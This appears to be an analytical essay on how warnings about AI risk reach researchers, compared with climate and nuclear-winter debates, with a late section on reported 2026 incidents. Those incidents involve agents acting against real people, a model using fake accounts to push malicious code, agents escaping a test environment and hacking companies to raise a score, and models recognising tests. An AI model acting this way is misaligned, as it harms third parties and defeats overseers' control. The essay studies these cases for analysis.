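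In 2025 the *AI 2027* team handled the difficulty better by writing an essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, attended a workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Kapoor and Narayanan then joined Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, which Nicholas Carlini, another AI researcher, drafted.

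They still disagreed strongly about the long term. But they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models, and that whistleblowers need better protection. They also agreed that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to accelerate their own research.

They all thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team has since changed its mind. The policies did not depend on that date, so a sceptic can still support them. An AI researcher who has both a finding and a policy demand should publish them separately and say which measures would still make sense if the finding turned out to be wrong.

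### Insiders who say nothing

James Hansen complained that glaciologists who were privately alarmed about sea level would not say so in public. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, treats this kind of silence as a danger in itself. It lists impaired discussion of existential safety, along with unsafe races between developers, among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. This is an argument about what might go wrong, and the report does not measure how many researchers hold back.

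There is direct evidence that people at AI companies stay silent about their concerns, but it points to legal and financial pressure rather than fear of looking foolish. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns and that some feared retaliation. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. Better legal protection would help people who fear losing their job or their shares, but not people who fear looking foolish.

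Lifland's forecasts hint at something closer to scientific reticence. In 2021, when his median for AGI was 2060, he discounted early dates because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased towards them, or selected for believing in them. Over the next four years he moved his median 29 years earlier, to 2031. He was being cautious about what to believe rather than what to say, and he is only one forecaster. But a researcher who privately corrects for other people's alarm may end up too calm without hiding anything.

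No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they understate their worries in public. Until one does, the idea that they fear seeming alarmist rests on an analogy with climate science. In July, 1,171 employees signed a call to pace AI development, which suggests that speaking up has become easier, at least in a large group. Anyone who wants to know what researchers think should let them answer anonymously rather than infer worry or reassurance from their silence.

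### Comparisons with nuclear winter and climate change

Several writers have compared these dangers, though most focus more on the dangers themselves than on how experts receive warnings. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the one-sentence statement on extinction, which had set AI beside nuclear war. They thought this encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They proposed nuclear winter as a better model because its effects are uncertain and cascade through global systems. Their present-day examples were AI-written disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

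Their comparison is helpful for those harms, which do spread gradually from one system to another. It is less helpful for the argument that alarms AI researchers most, that a capable system could escape human control. Discussing disinformation instead does not answer that argument. Nuclear winter is also an awkward model of a gradual danger, because the smoke in the calculations rises within days.

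A climate campaigner's 2026 essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, comes closer to the question of how to warn people. The campaigner draws five lessons for AI safety:

- The 1.5°C target became "a cliff that wasn't there", and when 2024 exceeded it the movement had to explain that it had not lost.
- Campaigners treated adapting to climate change as surrender, and left it underfunded for decades.
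- They wrote China off as an obstacle, and it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels.
- They relied on facts and fear when people cared more about their daily lives.
- They expected a large enough crisis to bring about change by itself.

The first lesson is the best supported, as the reaction to "12 years" shows. It partly applies to AI, because arguing over when AGI will arrive can make everything before then seem safe. Second Thoughts makes the same point about most AI risks, which grow with each increase in capability, but notes one exception, since there may be a real threshold at which an AI system could escape human control. Nobody knows where that threshold is, which makes it a poor target, and Sagan's threshold has the same problem.

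The lesson about fear is weaker. The campaigner writes that doomsday messages produced "a lot of denial and helplessness", which goes beyond what experiments have found. The supporting survey, by Anthropic, found that 64 per cent of people worried about losing jobs and 27 per cent about rogue AI. That is useful for a campaign aimed at voters but provides little evidence about machine-learning researchers. The other three lessons concern politics and strategy more than how to address experts. The campaigner has long experience but presents the essay only as opinion.

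### Learning from false alarms

Landau-Taylor makes the most hostile comparison, in an essay in Palladium. He describes a cycle that he thinks began after the First World War. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Then some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with careful caveats. Activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. His examples are overpopulation, resource depletion, nuclear winter, global warming and, most recently, AI.

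This accurately describes how caveats disappear, and *AI 2027* fits it well. But the list of failures is less solid than it looks. The forecast of nuclear winter has not been tested, because the world has not had a large nuclear war. A warning can also look like a false alarm because people responded to it and removed the danger. Landau-Taylor counts pollution as an apocalypse that never came, but also explains that wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s.

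He does accept that each prediction has its own reasoning, and that readers should judge it on its technical merits. James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes no such concession in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He lists failed predictions of famine and overpopulation, then writes of people who warn about AI that "the question is not whether they are right, since they are not". One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million. But the World Health Organization has estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in the first two years, and the example is a poor one because a deadly pandemic did follow the warning.

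It is reasonable for past false alarms to lower trust. Most people cannot check a climate model or an argument about AI, so they judge by how similar warnings turned out. How much the failures should count depends on what the warners said. Suppose that experts warn of five unrelated dangers and give each a 10 per cent chance. If all five estimates are exactly right, the chance that none of the dangers occurs is:

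0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59 per cent

Five false alarms in a row would then be the most likely result, even though the experts had made no mistake. If they had called each danger 90 per cent likely, the chance of five failures would be:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Failed prophecies count heavily against people who were confident, but very little against people who said that something terrible was possible. We also cannot tell from them whether a new danger works in the same way as the old ones. Famine did not arrive when predicted partly because farmers grew more food, which has no bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

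*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a philosophy student, observes that nobody could look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true. So however dangerous the world is, everyone alive will always find that such predictions have failed so far.

The student proposes asking whether a group has made predictions that others could check, which is a better test than counting failures. Climate scientists pass this test because their models forecast the warming that followed. The student places people who predict an AI apocalypse closer to evangelical preachers than to climate scientists, citing decades in which AI researchers promised too much.

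That verdict now looks out of date for AI's capabilities. Williams points to a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July of that year. Williams also thinks Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. In both cases the sober-looking forecast was less accurate. This record makes it harder to dismiss new forecasts of AI's capabilities, but it does not test the separate claim that a very capable AI would turn against people.

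## Which patterns do not carry over to AI researchers?

Climate scientists study a danger that other people create, while many AI researchers help build the systems they are warned about. This is probably the largest of five differences that limit the comparison. AI researchers also lack an agreed theory of how a catastrophe would happen, and most people called AI doomers do not think it is too late to prevent one. Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell AI. Researchers can also watch AI systems misbehave on a small scale, which nobody can safely do with nuclear winter.

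### Warning the people who build it

A climatologist who accepts an alarming forecast can keep the same job, but an AI researcher who accepts one may have to ask whether to quit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that careful developers could reduce the danger, and he now runs Anthropic. Others have left, and Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for AI reform in September 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

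Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons resemble AI researchers more closely than climate scientists do, because evidence for nuclear winter counts against using the weapons they design. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) raises another comparison, with the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. But those veterans had already built the bomb by then, while many AI developers who give warnings are still working on the next model.

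Researchers who build AI could become defensive when warned about it, but the warning could also be more useful to them, since frightening messages work better on people who can do something about the danger. An engineer at an AI company may be able to delay a release, whereas someone reading about climate change cannot close a coal plant.

The difference is much smaller for most of the field. Thousands of the researchers Katja Grace surveyed publish on all kinds of machine learning, and few of them train the most advanced models. Someone who trains a model to read X-rays is perhaps as responsible for superintelligence as a climatologist who flies to conferences is for global warming. Studies of how AI researchers respond to warnings have not compared these people with staff at the leading companies, so we don't know whether the two groups react differently.

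### A scientific report without an agreed theory

When Michael Mann tells a climate doomist that warming would roughly stop once emissions reach net zero, he can point to a well-tested physical theory and to the IPCC's assessments of it. AI researchers have a body somewhat like the IPCC, but no comparable theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The writers had full control over the text and recommended no policies.

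Bengio and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Malfunctions include loss of control, the danger that most divides AI researchers, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The group judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

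The report's senior advisers had very different views of the danger. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a "normal technology", and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer Grace's survey because of its framing. They could agree on a summary of the evidence without agreeing on a probability. The writers considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically. They acknowledged that evidence about future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

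Researchers have also agreed on what to study next. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out research priorities. One is to develop tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A researcher who expects extinction and one who expects reassuring results can both support that work.

An AI researcher cannot correct an alarming estimate the way Mann corrects a climate doomist, because nobody can show by calculation that an estimate of 90 per cent is too high or that one of 1 per cent is too low.

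But climate science is less certain than the comparison suggests. Jem Bendell predicted that societies would collapse, though no one has a tested theory of how that happens, and nuclear winter researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The argument over AI resembles the disputes over these harder questions.

AI assessments also go out of date much faster. The February report covers evidence published before December 2025. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

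### "Doomist" and "doomer"

A climate doomist thinks nobody can now prevent disaster, but an AI doomer, despite the similar label, usually thinks disaster is likely unless people change course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Many of the most alarmed people have asked for drastic action, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the outcome was already settled. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, they wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with strong public support.

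Mann's complaint that doomism leads to inaction therefore does not apply to most AI doomers. Critics can still make the separate objections that they exaggerate the danger or that a ban would do more harm than good.

Some of the confusion comes from "P(doom)", because a single probability hides what a person expects others to do. Suppose that two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent if companies keep racing and 5 per cent if governments stop them. The first gives governments a 10 per cent chance of stopping the race, and the second gives them 60 per cent:

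First researcher: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 5% = 86%

Second researcher: 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 5% = 41%

The two agree completely about the technology and about what stopping would achieve. The first sounds much more like a doomer only because she has less faith in governments, and she may still campaign as hard as the second.

Some AI doomers do sound fatalistic. On April Fools' Day in 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying that he did not expect humanity to solve the alignment problem and proposing that it at least try to die with dignity. He still wanted people to work on the problem, and a year later he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

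A more common kind of fatalism concerns the race to build AI. Amodei wants to slow development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". If researchers think a rival will build a dangerous system anyway, a warning gives them little reason to stop. This reasoning is closer to climate doomism than most of what AI doomers say, because it treats other people's choices as fixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation can change companies' incentives. But a forecast that rivals will keep racing could still be correct.

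### Warnings from companies that sell AI

The heads of leading AI companies have come close to telling customers that their product might end civilisation, which oil companies have not usually done. Some critics suspect that these warnings are a form of advertising.

Soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in 2023, the computational linguist Emily Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from what their companies were doing. Her examples included data theft, heavy energy use and bias. CJR describes a related complaint, that executives exaggerate the danger to seem both all-powerful and responsible enough to be trusted with that power.

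David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made a different charge in 2026. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." He thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves, and that liability for harmful products should discipline them (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). When Amodei proposed new laws in November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

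Sacks's argument rests on fixed costs. If a law required an audit costing $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The audit could therefore protect the large company from competition even if it prevented no accidents. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but AI safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

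Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf points out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to favor a slowdown, since it could help the company stay ahead.

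The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is one reply to Sacks's suggestion that worried companies should simply slow down by themselves. Its signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked for tools that would let everyone slow down together (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder notes that they did not ask for a pause. The letter is weaker evidence that the workforce reached its view independently of management, because Amodei signed it and OpenAI helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

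Amodei's November proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. A company seeking protection might also want a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, or immunity from lawsuits if it follows the rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes immunity and says states should be free to go further in most areas.

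Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which a company would also want for commercial reasons. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution was valuable.

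As with the weapons laboratories, a motive does not settle whether the danger is real. The charge of hype also fits Hinton and Yoshua Bengio poorly, since neither runs a company that sells advanced AI. The older disputes were not completely different in this respect, because Ronald Reagan used nuclear winter to promote his missile shield.

A machine-learning researcher at a university might still see a company's warning as an advertisement. The surveys of AI researchers have not tested this, although it would be easy to show respondents the same warning under a company's name and under a university's name.

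### Small failures that people can observe

AI researchers can give a model a task and watch what it does, whereas nobody can test nuclear winter by burning a hundred cities. The AI tests are sometimes more realistic than the researchers intended.

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had been working on a cybersecurity puzzle that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

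Most such runs involved one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine among that model's 43 runs, which would leave one in the 79 runs with other models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

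*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to test whether the model had simply mistaken real people for part of the exercise, which would have been reassuring. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

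In 2022, some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and they now have some. The incident shows that a model can use deception to complete an ordinary task, even when its developer has tried to train it not to. This weakens the objection that developers will fix such problems as part of their normal work.

This incident does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The published findings describe a model trying to finish a puzzle, and do not establish that it wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. AISI had also removed protections that ordinary users encounter. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from this incident has to argue that future models will keep the same tendency, become far more capable and get past whatever defences people have built by then.

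Amodei (2026) makes such an argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, about a different incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities will rise quickly while alignment does not improve. The worry is reasonable, but the incident is evidence only of the agents' capabilities and alignment at the time, not of how either will change.

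Even the frequency of misbehaviour depends heavily on what people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three in a first search of its records and the fourth later, and the wider search turned up nothing else as serious. The table compares those searches with AISI's test:

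| Records or runs | Incidents | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's first search, of cyber tests with possible internet access | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |

AISI and Anthropic counted somewhat different kinds of misbehaviour, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In most of the 481 million records, the model also had no opportunity to attack anyone. The lowest rate would mislead someone who wanted to know how an unrestricted agent behaves, and the highest would mislead an ordinary user.

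A clean test record can mislead too. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, that is:

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 per cent

At that rate, a model that people use a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful if it recognises tests. Newer models behaved better in the follow-up to AISI's incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

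METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Warners and sceptics could each quote part of this review. The risk may not stay low, since the next model could be more capable.

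Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. Anyone can download temperature records, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the details could help its competitors. AI misbehaviour is easier to observe than nuclear winter, but often only for people to whom a company has given access.

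The nuclear winter dispute also had small-scale evidence, which weakens the contrast with AI. The Kuwait oil fires were a real test of how smoke behaves. Carl Sagan overestimated their effects beforehand, and his critics read too much into the results afterwards. People could make both mistakes with an AI incident, because a catastrophe would involve systems and conditions that no small test reproduces.

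### The cost of waiting and of being wrong

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench useless rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Climate policy involves the same choice, but AI changes faster, which makes both mistakes worse.

If engineers need 18 months to develop a safeguard and dangerous systems are five years away, the engineers can gather evidence for three and a half years before they start. If the systems are one year away, the engineers are already six months late. When nobody knows which is true, waiting for proof means betting that the systems are five years away. Mann compares climate change to a highway on which a driver who misses one exit can take the next, but people might not get another chance after losing control of a highly capable AI system.

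A needless delay also does more harm when progress is fast. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate, as METR estimated, a 90-day wait postpones progress that would once have taken 180 days. Some of that progress could be in medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, is unusually aware of this harm but still wants to slow down.

The timing of a pause also matters. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, the people who demanded a pause in 2023 could have been right about the danger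 but wrong to ask for a pause then, though the extra time might still have helped governments prepare.

Forecasts about AI also fail sooner than most climate forecasts. Amodei's 6-to-12-month forecast will run out between March and September 2027. Politicians may lose patience before then. VandeHei and Allen note that the companies' November appeals repeated their September ones, and that no new laws had passed in between. Curi (2026) had already reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability.
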